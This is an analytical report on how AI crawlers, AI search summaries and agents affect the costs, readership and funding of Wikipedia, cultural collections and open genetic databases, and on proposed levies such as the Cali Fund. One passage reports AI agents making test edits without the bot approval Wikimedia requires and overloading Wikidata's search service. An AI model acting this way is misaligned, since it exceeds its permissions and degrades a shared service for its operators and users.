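Wikipedia is more exposed than the Protein Data Bank to higher serving costs and to the loss of users and contributors. Journals require scientists to deposit protein structures, but Wikipedia relies on volunteers. A few of its readers edit articles or give money, and fewer people will visit if AI products answer their questions first. Wikipedia also serves its pages to anyone, and crawlers request a great many of them. Libraries, museums and archives face the same crawlers with far less money.

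### Why a crawler costs more than a reader

The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia and several sister projects, including Wikimedia Commons, which held 144 million images, videos and other files in 2025. According to Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, the Foundation has two main data centres and five smaller ones that keep a cache (stored copies) of recently requested pages closer to readers. If the nearest centre has no copy of an article, the request goes to a main data centre, which looks up the page and sends it back.

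If 10,000 people in one region read the same article in a day, they may need only one request to the main data centre, because a stored copy nearby can serve the rest. A crawler that reads 10,000 obscure articles nobody there has opened lately needs 10,000 requests. Human readers can also cause many requests when a famous person dies, because editors keep changing the article and each change makes the stored copies out of date.

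*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) is the source of the Foundation's figure that bots account for at least 65 percent of this expensive traffic. It puts their share of page views at only about 35 percent, which implies that a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. The three Foundation employees identified bots by checking which visitors ran a page's JavaScript, as ordinary browsers do. A bot that runs a full browser would be counted as a person, so bots' true share could well be higher.

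They also reported that bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting pictures for AI models. This left less spare capacity for sudden surges. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English article had 2.8 million views in a day, which the system could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, filling some of the Foundation's connections for about an hour and slowing page loads for some readers.

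The Foundation may have contributed to the problem. A Wikipedia editor who signs as HaeB pointed out in the comments on the article that developers could download Wikipedia's text in bulk, but that there had been no such file for Commons images for over a decade. Anyone who wanted the images had to request them one by one. The Foundation's rules at the time limited bots to 25 megabits per second for media files. Assuming an average file size of 4 megabytes, copying all of Commons at that speed would take nearly six years. Birgit Müller, who co-wrote the article, replied that bots also scraped material that was already available in bulk, because their operators preferred tools that work on any website.

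### Crawler traffic in 2026

*Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a paper commissioned by the Swiss Wikimedia association, gives newer figures. Monthly page views by bots that identify themselves fell from a peak of 5.9 billion in October 2023 to 3.5 billion in March 2026. Views by bots that don't identify themselves peaked at 4.5 billion in September 2025 and have since fallen to roughly 3 billion a month, judging by the paper's percentages. Together the two groups account for 35 percent of views, the same share as in early 2025.

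Tarkowski and Valdelli say that bot traffic has fallen but also that it continues to grow. Their monthly figures support the claim that it has fallen. For costs, they rely on the Foundation's 2025 figures of 50 and 65 percent, so their paper can't show whether crawlers became more expensive in 2026.

The bots are also changing. In October 2026 the Foundation said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had made millions of automated requests to its services, and it linked the agents to OpenAI. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), they sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service of Wikidata, Wikimedia's machine-readable database of facts. The Foundation thinks this may have contributed to a partial outage there in May. Agents also made test edits without the approval Wikimedia requires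 for bots. Developers can stop crawling an encyclopedia for a while once they have copied it for training, but agents return whenever a task calls for information.

### Libraries, museums and archives

In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, which works on open access to cultural collections, sent a short survey to mailing lists for people who run such collections. Weinberg reports in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* that the lab received 43 responses from institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania, and that 39 respondents had noticed more traffic. Of those 39, 27 blamed bots at least in part, seven thought bots might be responsible, three didn't blame bots, and two couldn't tell. The lab then interviewed 17 institutions by video call or email.

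Weinberg warns that people with bot trouble were probably more likely to answer, so 39 out of 43 can't be taken as the share of all libraries affected. The institutions also judged for themselves that bots were to blame. Few had counted bots before their sites slowed down or crashed, and some bots hide what they are. Seven of the 43 were taking no measures against bots, and some had noticed bots but suffered no real effect.

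The interviews and examples are more informative than the percentages. One collection had about 500 visits on a normal day and around 10,000 on one day each month. That spike raises the monthly total by less than two thirds but the busiest day twentyfold, so the institution must either pay for capacity it rarely uses or let the site fail. At the University of North Carolina's library, people made about 15 searches containing "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024. On 4 December alone, the library received 11,329 such searches from thousands of internet addresses.

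Most of the costs were for staff time, extra servers and services that filter out bots. One company that hosts collections for other institutions had raised its fees by 10 percent. An institution that used Amazon's servers noted that it was also paying Amazon for protection from bots, some of which ran on the same company's servers.

Weinberg found no sign that bots preferred openly licensed collections to other online collections. A library that dropped its open licence would therefore save nothing on server costs, and lawful users would lose their right to reuse the material.

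In the same month, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members, which mostly hold research papers and data, about bots. Over 90 percent of the 66 that responded encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week, according to Knowledgespeak. The two surveys agree, but they share the same main weakness, since members with bot problems had more reason to reply.

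Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Sustaining the Commons in the AI Economy* (2026) covers a wider field, including journals, preprint servers and scientific databases. It is a landscape scan, a review of known problems and responses, and it reports that bot visits sometimes exceed human ones but can't establish how common that is. It found that bot operators routinely get round technical barriers and that voluntary rules have not changed behaviour on a large scale. It favours cooperation between AI companies and collections. The project behind the scan exists to bring those two groups together, which may make cooperation look more promising than the scan's evidence suggests.

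### Fewer readers

People viewed 8 percent fewer Wikipedia pages in 2025 than in 2024, and views fell by an average of 11.7 percent in the first five months of 2026, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli. The 12.4 billion human views in May 2026 were the fewest in any month since the Wikimedia Foundation began collecting this data in 2015.

These counts depend on telling people from bots. If the Foundation gets better at spotting disguised bots, its count of human views falls even if no readers have left. One collection in the GLAM-E Lab's survey cut its monthly total from one million visits to 125,000 after removing suspected bots. Even a real decline could have several causes, and a Foundation manager has blamed both generative AI and social media.

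In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) isolated one possible cause. In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the search results. It did not introduce them by default in Germany or France until 2025. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. The researchers could therefore compare search-engine visits to the same articles in different languages. This table shows the averages for about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German.

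| Monthly search visits per article | December 2023 – April 2024 | May – December 2024 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

If the English articles had lost the same percentage as the German ones, they would have had 3,764 visits each. They had 3,559, or 5.45 percent fewer. The same calculation with the French articles gives 4.82 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

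Most of the fall in the English row also appears in the German row, so something other than AI Overviews caused that part, perhaps including the time of year. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all the editions equally, such as people everywhere turning to ChatGPT, but not of a separate event that affected only English readers after May 2024. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes how the study measures referrals.

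American visits probably fell by more than 5 percent. If Americans made up 40 percent of the search traffic and accounted for all the lost visits, their visits fell by nearly 14 percent. But 100 million visits a month is less than 1 percent of Wikipedia's human page views across all languages, so the American launch explains only a small part of the later decline. Google has since brought AI Overviews to more than 100 countries, which must have increased the effect but also means that German and French readers no longer provide a comparison.

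Links in AI summaries can offset some of the loss. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI Overviews increased the number of comments and commenters on Reddit, which the summaries often link to. Wikipedia is also one of the sources AI Overviews cite most, but it already ranked near the top of ordinary search results, so it had less visibility to gain.

Lyu and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles that resemble ChatGPT's answers with articles that don't. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, views fell more for the similar articles, at least among popular, recently created ones. This is good evidence that some readers switched to ChatGPT, but it can't show how many, because readers may also have left the articles used for comparison.

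### Fewer contributors

The evidence on contributors is strongest for Stack Overflow. Besides the study that found a 25 percent fall in activity, Burtch and colleagues found that people took part less and asked fewer questions there after ChatGPT's release.

Stack Overflow is a poor guide to how AI affects Wikipedia. Programmers post questions there because they need answers, so if ChatGPT supplies one, neither the question nor the replies appear on the site. Wikipedia's editors write mainly for other people. AI can still reduce their number by drawing away readers who might have become editors, but that would probably take years to show. Lyu and colleagues found only weak evidence of reduced editing.

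AI also gives the remaining editors more to do. Noroozian and colleagues cite research showing that AI-generated text on Wikipedia has increased. This text often looks convincing but contains errors or faulty citations, and small language editions have few people to check it. The extra work could reduce Wikipedia's capacity even if the number of editors stayed the same.

### The losses against Wikimedia's money

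The Wikimedia Foundation is well off for a charity. It received $168.2 million in contributions in the year to June 2024, according to its audited accounts. Its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) were $271.6 million at the end of that year, nearly $17 million more than a year earlier. Its total revenue the following year was about $208 million.

Mueller and colleagues don't say what crawlers cost in dollars. According to notes from a 2025 session, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, about 40 engineers keep the sites running. If each costs $250,000 a year and crawlers take up all their time, a rough upper estimate of the staff cost is $10 million a year. Lost donations can be estimated by assuming that they fall by 8 percent, in line with page views in 2025.

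| | Million US dollars a year |
|---|---:|
| All the engineers' time (assumed) | 10.0 |
| 8 percent of contributions | 13.5 |
| **Total** | **23.5** |
| Total revenue, year to June 2025 | about 208 |

Extra servers and bandwidth would add to this. Even so, the total is about 11 percent of revenue, and the Foundation's net assets could cover it for more than a decade, though it can't freely spend all of them. The 2024 accounts end before most of the fall in readers, so they can't show whether donations follow page views. Tarkowski and Valdelli say nobody has precisely measured how much money and how many editors search traffic brought to Wikimedia.

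A continuing decline would matter much more than the current one. If human page views fell by 10 percent a year for five years, they would be down 41 percent. If donations per view stayed the same, the Foundation would lose about $69 million a year, far more than crawlers could plausibly cost it. The Foundation also has less control over this loss, because it can limit crawlers' requests but can't make people visit.

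### What Wikimedia Enterprise sells

Wikimedia Enterprise is the Foundation's paid service for companies that use its content heavily. It started in 2021, before ChatGPT, with Google as its first paying customer. Customers get articles and other data through a direct connection, faster and in larger volumes than by scraping web pages. Free plans offer limited updates. The connection now covers Commons images, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. In April 2025, HaeB had found no Enterprise product that covered them.

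Enterprise can charge without changing the open licence because its customers pay only for delivery, much as ECMWF's customers do, and not for permission to use the text. Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text, even for profit, as long as they credit it and share adapted versions under the same terms, and Enterprise customers have the same rights and duties.

Unlike ECMWF's customers, a company that only trains models has little reason to pay for faster access to new data. Companies that run AI search products have more reason to, because their products look up pages while answering questions, and an election or a death can make yesterday's article wrong. The Foundation also makes free access less attractive to heavy users by limiting how fast bots may download, and it refers those who need more to Enterprise.

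Wikimedia Enterprise reported revenue of $8.3 million for the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million the year before. That averages about $640,000 for each of its 13 commercial customers, though the count includes companies on trial and some that paid in kind. The revenue was 4 percent of the Foundation's total, before subtracting the cost of running the service.

In November 2025 the Foundation publicly asked AI developers to credit Wikipedia and use the paid service, as PYMNTS's *Wikipedia Urges AI Companies to Stop Website Scraping* reported. In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th birthday, it announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, but did not disclose the financial terms. Tarkowski and Valdelli wrote in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the major AI developers missing from the list.

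### Depending on the heaviest users

Khattar and Kostakis (2026) agree in *Mining the commons* that AI companies should pay for heavy use. They worry that once the Foundation relies on the money, a few large customers could influence its priorities by threatening to leave, and that volunteers would have little say because the terms are secret. Khattar and Kostakis compare this to enclosure, the fencing-off of shared farmland for private profit.

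They propose capping the share of the budget that any one client or industry can provide, and seeking more public and charitable funding. They would also earmark the AI companies' payments for smaller language editions, community governance and support for contributors.

The Wikimedia Foundation was pursuing such deals before the scraping crisis, and Google was a customer years earlier. The Foundation defends the service by saying that companies should pay for their heavy use so that donors don't have to subsidise it. On that view the payments only recover costs, and if a customer left, most of the cost of serving it would go too. The risk that the Foundation will come to depend on the payments grows once they exceed the cost of serving the companies, because it would start to spend the surplus on other things. Outsiders can't tell whether payments exceed costs, because the Foundation hasn't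 published what crawlers cost.

Enterprise brings in only 4 percent of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue, so the danger is still small. Capping each client at 5 percent of revenue would let each one pay about $10 million, more than all 13 customers paid together. A cap on the whole industry could matter much sooner. If Enterprise grew by another 148 percent in a year and other income stayed the same, it would bring in about $20.6 million, or 9 percent of revenue. Volunteers would also find a cap hard to check while contracts are secret, so the Foundation should first publish each client's share.

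Earmarking fits badly with cost recovery. Money that pays for the servers AI companies use can't also fund the Swahili edition. If the Foundation spends it on small editions instead, donors are still paying for the servers, and the charge becomes closer to a levy on commercial use. Khattar and Kostakis call for a levy, but it would need a different justification, based on what companies gain rather than the costs they impose.

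Neither version replaces lost readers, since a company could pay its full Enterprise bill without sending anyone to Wikipedia. Petrillo and Müller stress that companies should credit and link to Wikipedia because its mission depends on people finding the site and becoming readers, editors and donors.

### What blocking does to researchers

Many institutions respond to crawlers by blocking them, but they often can't tell a company's crawler from a historian's. They usually start with robots.txt, a file in which they ask bots to stay away from parts of a site. Respondents to the GLAM-E Lab's survey said many AI crawlers ignored it. Noroozian and colleagues point out that it is also too crude to separate commercial training from research, web archiving or the work of heritage bodies. It therefore keeps out researchers who follow the rules without stopping the crawlers that ignore them.

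Firewalls work better but affect more people. Some institutions in the survey blocked everyone in Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil. One collection's filter misidentified a school as a bot, and the staff could not override it. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of real visits, a site with 125,000 of them a month turns away 1,250, and most of the people blocked probably never complain.

Blocking also makes research harder to find, because search engines and scholarly indexes crawl repositories to list their contents. COAR (2025) reported that some members had accidentally blocked these services along with the AI bots. Papers missing from the indexes are still free to read, but few people will find them.

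Restrictions on crawlers affect large companies least, because they can pay for access or employ engineers to get round a block, and some already hold copies from earlier years. A doctoral student who wants to study how museums describe their objects has no old copy and lacks the money to do either. Invest in Open Infrastructure warns that restrictions meant to protect open collections may therefore concentrate data in the richest firms.

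Wikipedia can limit this harm because researchers can still download its text in bulk. The limits on Commons images are a bigger problem. HaeB argues that they weaken volunteers' right to copy a whole project and run it elsewhere, which is one of their main safeguards if the Foundation acts against their interests. A small library with a single server often has no bulk file to offer, and if it blocks a country, it loses only its readers there.

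## The Cali Fund, a levy on users of genetic sequence data

Wikimedia Enterprise charges companies for data delivery, whereas the Cali Fund asks them for a share of their income, however much genetic data they download. Governments created the fund in 2024 under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a treaty that nearly every country has joined, though the United States has not. They named AI services among the sectors that should pay, but contributions are voluntary. By 20 October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

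### Sequence data and the countries it comes from

"Digital sequence information" is the convention's term for genetic data held on computers, such as the order of the chemical letters in a stretch of DNA. Governments have never agreed on a definition, and the 2022 decision to set up a payment scheme did not contain one, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Makowska-Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, describes the term as covering DNA, RNA and protein sequences, but counts only published DNA and RNA when she gives numbers. Whether the term includes protein sequences matters for AlphaFold, which was trained partly on those in UniProt.

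Most public sequence data pass through the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration, in which public institutions in the United States, Europe and Japan share their records. Makowska-Curran cites an estimate that the collaboration supports about 95 percent of public sequence databases. Anyone can search or copy these databases for free.

Physical samples are subject to stricter rules. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement attached to the convention and in force since 2014, a user needs the providing country's informed consent and must agree terms with it. Suppose a company wants a bacterium from Brazilian soil because one of its enzymes works in cold water and would improve a washing powder. To collect it, the company needs Brazil's consent and a contract, which might include a share of sales. But if a university has already published the bacterium's genome, the company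 can download the enzyme's gene, order a synthetic copy and use it to make the enzyme in yeast without contacting Brazil.

Brazil, South Africa and India are among the countries that objected to this, according to Dialogue Earth. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) describes drug, biotechnology and cosmetics companies using the databases for free and often making large profits. Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their permit laws to sequence data, but Makowska-Curran reports that they can do little to enforce them on databases that pool sequences from around the world.

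The washing-powder company's download is unpaid use for the university and the database that produced the data, because it cost them almost nothing. Brazil may have lost a contract, which resembles drain through lost sales, but it did not produce the data. The gap in the rules also opened before AI companies took an interest in sequences, and it is hard to say how many contracts countries would otherwise have signed. The countries' case for payment rests on fairness and need, since they protect the habitats the organisms live in. Makowska-Curran cites an estimate that the world spends $124 billion to $143 billion a year on biodiversity, about $700 billion less than is needed.

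### What governments agreed in Cali

Delegates adopted the fund's rules at about 7:30 a.m. on 2 November 2024, at the end of the convention's sixteenth conference (COP16) in Cali, Colombia (Ramakrishnan, *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments*, 2024). Many African and Latin American countries had wanted a binding scheme. Drafts included the words "will" and "shall", but under the final text companies "should" pay (Dwyer, *Revealed*, Carbon Brief, 2025). Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) described the contributions as "indicative".

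The decision lists seven sectors:

- pharmaceuticals
- nutraceuticals, such as food supplements
- cosmetics
- animal and plant breeding
- biotechnology
- laboratory equipment for sequencing and for using sequence data
- information, scientific and technical services related to sequence data, including AI

A company in one of these sectors should pay if it uses sequence data, directly or indirectly, and its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The rate is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. Universities and public research institutes are not expected to pay under the decision.

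At least half of the Cali Fund's money should go to needs identified by indigenous peoples and local communities. The rest is mainly for developing countries. Recipients can spend the money on conservation, national biodiversity plans, research, and their own capacity to produce, analyse and store sequence data. The money could pay for a sequencing laboratory in Peru, for example, but no share is set aside for the international databases. A company could pay in full without any of its money reaching the institutions that checked, stored and delivered the data, and those institutions would still depend on grants and governments.

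The design does have an advantage for the databases, which can stay free and open because a company's payment doesn't depend on how much it downloads. A student who needs 10,000 sequences pays nothing, whereas Landsat's price of $600 per scene deterred that kind of user.

### What a firm would owe

The table applies both rates to two invented companies, each with revenue of £10 billion, and to Britain's two largest drug companies, using 2024 figures from Dwyer.

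| Company | Revenue | Pre-tax profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seed company (invented) | £10 billion | £500 million | £5 million | £10 million |
| AI company (invented) | £10 billion | a loss | nothing | £10 million |
| AstraZeneca | £41 billion | £6.6 billion | £66 million | £41 million |
| GSK | £31 billion | £3.5 billion | £35 million | £31 million |

The loss-making AI company counts as a contributor because its assets and sales both exceed the thresholds. It owes £10 million if the levy is based on revenue, but nothing if it is based on profit.

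The two rates come to the same amount when profit is a tenth of revenue. Below that margin, paying on profit is cheaper, and above it, paying on revenue is. The wording of the rates joins them with "or" and doesn't name who chooses. Since payment is voluntary, the company does, and a finance director would presumably pick the smaller amount:

$$\text{payment} = \min(0.01 \times \text{profit},\ 0.001 \times \text{revenue})$$

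Makowska-Curran's results fit this rule. In her model, most sectors pay on profit, but most drug companies pay on revenue because their margins are high, and AstraZeneca and GSK would do the same.

A government that wrote the levy into law could require companies to pay on revenue, so that fast-growing AI companies that are losing money would also have to pay. But a charge on revenue takes a larger share of profit from businesses with thin margins. A wholesaler of laboratory supplies with revenue of £10 billion and a profit of £100 million would pay £10 million, a tenth of its profit, while AstraZeneca would pay less than a hundredth of its profit.

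Companies also dispute which revenue should count. In late October 2026 the president of the next conference, COP17, asked ministers whether companies should pay on their total income or could choose to count only the products that use sequence data (COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources*). If 3 percent of the seed company's revenue came from such products, its revenue-based bill would fall from £10 million to £300,000. That seems fairer to a company that uses little sequence data, but somebody would have to establish which of its products use it.

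### Proving who uses the data

Open databases don't have a customer list. A company can download everything without a contract and work from a copy on its own computers for months. Drug companies already do this with the Protein Data Bank.

The finished product may not contain any trace of the data either. Suppose scientists at a drug company want to block a human protein. They compare its gene with related genes in hundreds of animals and bacteria, find a part that evolution has hardly changed, and design a chemical that sticks to it. The pill contains no genetic material, and the patent might not mention the sequences. Whether this counts as "indirect use" is unsettled. Makowska-Curran notes that the 2024 decision covers direct and indirect users without defining either.

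AI makes the chain longer, because a developer could train a model on millions of sequences and sell access to the drug company, whose scientists would never open a sequence database. If both companies count as users, the fund collects twice on the same data. If only the developer counts and it is losing money, the fund may collect nothing. Zable and Verhulst's practitioners also complained that data is hard to trace after training, and that problem has to be solved before anyone can charge a levy.

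The sector list avoids some of this work. A government could assume that any large drug, seed or cosmetics company uses sequence data, and calculate the payment from its audited accounts. This costs little to administer but is crude. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations told AFP that the mechanism is based on mistaken ideas about how drug companies use the data to look for new medicines. His objection is fair for companies that rarely use sequences. However, the industry would probably prefer to pay only on relevant products, and that would depend on the companies' own account of which products are relevant.

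The law could require companies above the thresholds to pay unless they show that they don't use genetic data. Dwyer points out that under the present rules a company contributes only if it acknowledges using the data and then decides to pay.

GSK instead suggested a subscription, with organisations that access open sequence databases paying into the fund according to their size. That would produce a list of users. But a subscription only works if non-subscribers get less access or none, so the databases could no longer be fully open. A company could also avoid paying by getting the sequences from someone else.

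### What companies have paid

The fund opened in February 2025 and received its first payment on 19 November, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025). TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation, gave $1,000, although the company was too small to meet the thresholds. Its chief executive, Paul Oldham, whose research had helped governments draw up the list of sectors, called the payment an "ice-breaker".

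By October 2026, two more companies had contributed. Prozomix, also British, gave $5,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM gave $1,085. Another two had pledged a total of $3,571. A company with sales of $50 million would owe $50,000 if its contribution were based on revenue, about seven times the total the fund had received.

Dwyer used freedom of information law to obtain emails between the British environment ministry and the drug industry. In December 2024 an official asked AstraZeneca whether it would like to be an early contributor, mentioning "positive signals" from other companies. AstraZeneca replied that it was still assessing its position, and in January it declined a meeting with the convention's staff. GSK had nobody available for the meeting. When the official offered to include GSK in the launch publicity, the company said it was waiting for clarification on several points. The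 launch press release quoted no company and announced no donations.

The emails cover two companies and a trade association in one country and end in April 2025, so they can't show why, for example, a French cosmetics company or a Japanese seed company hasn't paid. But the reasons in them match what other people close to the fund have said since.

One objection is cost. In August 2024 GSK told the ministry that a payment based on revenue "would be disproportionate" and could hinder new medicines and vaccines. A month earlier, a study for the ministry by the consultancy ICF had compared a compulsory levy on profits or revenue with a flat fee and a subscription. It concluded that all would do some harm to innovation, but a levy on profits would do the least. ICF estimated that a compulsory 1 percent levy on the profits of large British companies that depend on sequence data would raise nearly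 £64 million. That is less than the £72 million that AstraZeneca and GSK alone would pay on the revenue base in the table, probably because ICF counted profits made in Britain and the table uses worldwide accounts.

Companies also worry about paying when their rivals don't, and Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, called it a collective action problem, and said she thought industry bodies were behind most of the hesitation because they did not want to set a precedent. The emails partly support her. In October 2024 the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry urged the government to delay agreeing the details or, failing that, to back a voluntary scheme proposed by Japan and South Korea. Five months later it wrote that the fund was unlikely to attract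 significant contributors, and that incentives to pay were "already weak". In the same document it insisted that payment stay voluntary and asked Britain to discourage countries from putting the scheme into national law. The weak incentives are a fair criticism of the fund, but they result from payment being voluntary, which the association had asked for.

The fear of paying twice is better founded. The fund is supposed to certify that contributors have shared their benefits, but countries with their own laws on sequence data don't have to accept the certificate. India secured late amendments in Cali that helped developing countries keep their sovereign rights over genetic resources, according to Ramakrishnan. A drug company could therefore pay the fund £41 million and still face a claim from India. The Straits Times reports that companies also want safeguards on how recipients spend the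 money. No country has a law that gives companies a reason to contribute, and none is discussing one, Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP.

### Who would pay if companies took part

Makowska-Curran, of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, estimated what the fund could raise by applying the 2024 rates to the accounts of 21,690 companies in 100 countries. If all of them paid, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year. With what she considers realistic voluntary participation, it would receive $929 million, close to the $1 billion a year that the fund's designers mentioned. The table splits both totals using the shares she gives for each sector.

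| Million US dollars a year | Everyone pays | Realistic voluntary payment | Proportion paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pharmaceuticals | 947 | 461 | 49% |
| Information and technical services, including AI | 907 | 103 | 11% |
| The other five sectors | 1,746 | 365 | 21% |
| **Total** | **3,600** | **929** | **26%** |

The last column is based on research finding that large, well-known companies with a public reputation to protect are more likely to join voluntary environmental schemes than companies that sell to other businesses. Drug companies are in the first group, and companies that sell them protein models are in the second. On these assumptions, AI and technical services would be the second-largest source of money under a compulsory levy but would provide only about a ninth of the money under a voluntary one.

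The model handles company accounts well, producing $24.7 million a year for Norway against $24.8 million in a separate study of Norwegian companies. But the accounts don't show whether the companies use sequence data. The $907 million for information and AI services is surprisingly high, given that the model leaves out all American companies because the United States is not a party to the convention. The sector probably includes many software and engineering firms whose work has nothing to do with genes. The $3.6 billion estimate is therefore probably too high for the countries it covers, though adding American drug and AI companies would raise it.

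American companies can still contribute. In 2025, Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, was the first to announce that it intended to contribute, but it had paid nothing by December.

Actual participation is far below any scenario in the model. At most two eligible companies have paid, since TierraViva AI is below the thresholds. Makowska-Curran warns that voluntary schemes usually start slowly and speed up as more members join, so her $929 million figure is for an established fund. The model can't show whether the fund will get through that early period.

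Income would also be unsteady. About 17 percent of the companies changed category between the years used to determine eligibility and 2023, for example by going from a small profit to a loss, which would reduce a small payment to none. Payments from drug companies would be steadier because most would pay on revenue, but the fund would then rely heavily on the industry whose trade bodies have opposed the rates most openly.

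### Who would receive it

The 2024 decision divides the money between countries based on how rich they are in species, where the sequenced organisms came from, and how much help they need. The second criterion follows most directly from the argument about Brazil's bacterium, but using it alone would send the money to the wrong places. Makowska-Curran finds that 47.8 percent would go to the group made up mostly of Western Europe, Canada and Australia, and 6.4 percent to Africa. Canada would gain more than any other country. Rich countries have more laboratories, and their scientists have sequenced many of the organisms that live nearby. The weather exchange has a similar imbalance, with the fewest stations in the countries that most need better forecasts.

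The formula for combining scores also affects how much each country receives. Suppose country A scores 0.9 for sequences and 0.1 for need, while country B scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores gives each country 1, so they receive equal amounts. Multiplying them gives A 0.09 and B 0.25, so B receives nearly three times as much. Makowska-Curran found that changing the formula and the method of putting different measures on one scale could move up to 13.3 percentage points of the money away from Western countries without any change in the official weights.

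With equal weights and an additive formula, Africa would gain $140 million a year after subtracting what its own companies pay, and Latin America and the Caribbean would gain $90 million. The Western group would pay in $322 million more than it received, and Asia and the Pacific $367 million more. That leaves a gap of $459 million, and Eastern Europe, the only region missing, could hardly receive that much. The gap is almost exactly half of $929 million, so the calculation probably leaves out the half reserved for indigenous peoples and local communities. If so, including that money would increase the gains to Africa and Latin America.

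### What COP17 decided

The convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Ministers from Zimbabwe and Norway led talks on whether to start operating the fund immediately or wait for more refined rules. The conference ended with agreement on all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The terms below come from the conference president's draft, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, so the final wording may differ.

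The draft keeps the rates at 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue and still does not specify who chooses between them. If there is money for it, a working group will recommend changes to the next conference, which Ecuador will host in 2028. The draft also calls for a study of the idea of paying only on relevant products, and governments, companies and communities can submit views on what "direct and indirect use" means.

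Companies that pay into the fund would receive yearly certificates on a transitional basis, but it is still undecided whether these would protect them from being charged again under national rules on access and benefit-sharing. The draft's opening paragraphs leave those rules unchanged, and countries would be asked what they would have to change in their own laws to recognise the certificates. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise waiting until 2028 to pay.

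The draft also contains a temporary formula for dividing the money. Half would go to developing countries and to countries moving from planned to market economies. Of that half, 20 percent would be divided equally, 10 percent would favour countries with lower incomes, and 70 percent would follow a biodiversity index already used by the Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, with nine tenths of it going to those in developing countries. The formula ignores where the sequences came from, which avoids the result that favoured Canada but also means that the payments are not tied to the data they are supposed to pay for.

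The fund could use this formula before the 2028 conference only if it reaches $150 million. The first half would then provide $15 million in equal shares, $7.5 million according to income and $52.5 million according to biodiversity. The requirement is a sensible safeguard, because dividing $7,085 among more than a hundred countries would give each less than $71 and cost far more in staff time. But it also means that the fund has not yet helped any forest or community, and companies have said they want to know what their money will do.

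A few large payers could get the fund there. In Makowska-Curran's model, the 100 biggest contributors would give an average of nearly $10 million each, so 16 companies paying that much for a year would be enough. AstraZeneca and GSK could do it alone in two years, together paying about $95 million a year on the revenue base. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), issued when the conference closed, reported nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from other sources and did not mention the Cali Fund.

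## Proposed licence conditions and AI levies

The Cali Fund asks AI companies to pay only if they use genetic data, and payment is voluntary. Broader proposals would apply to AI developers in general, either by attaching conditions to data or by charging a share of revenue. Conditions look easier because most open data already come with a licence.

### What open licences ask of a developer

Wikipedia and ECMWF use licences from Creative Commons, an American non-profit that builds its licences from four terms. Its guidance describes what a cautious developer would do to follow each term, even where the law might not require it.

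| Term | What a cautious developer would do | When the term takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Link to the source of the training data, and to the individual work where the system can trace an answer to it | On publicly sharing the work or an adaptation |
| ShareAlike | Use the same licence for any model or output that builds on the material and goes public | On publicly sharing an adaptation |
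| NonCommercial | Avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model | On any use that needs copyright permission |
| NoDerivatives | Leave the material out of the training data | On publicly sharing an adaptation |

A licence permits uses that copyright would otherwise forbid. A developer can therefore disregard the licence's conditions if the material has no copyright or an exception covers the use.

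Even a willing developer would find it hard to give attribution for a trained model's outputs. Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) points out that one web page may contain text from one person, comments from another and images from a third, while the developer knows only the page's address. A chatbot could list its training datasets, but it could not easily identify which of them shaped a particular sentence. Systems that look up pages while answering can credit them much more easily. That would help Wikipedia, which needs visitors, but it would bring no money to a database funded by grants.

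### Whether share-alike reaches a trained model

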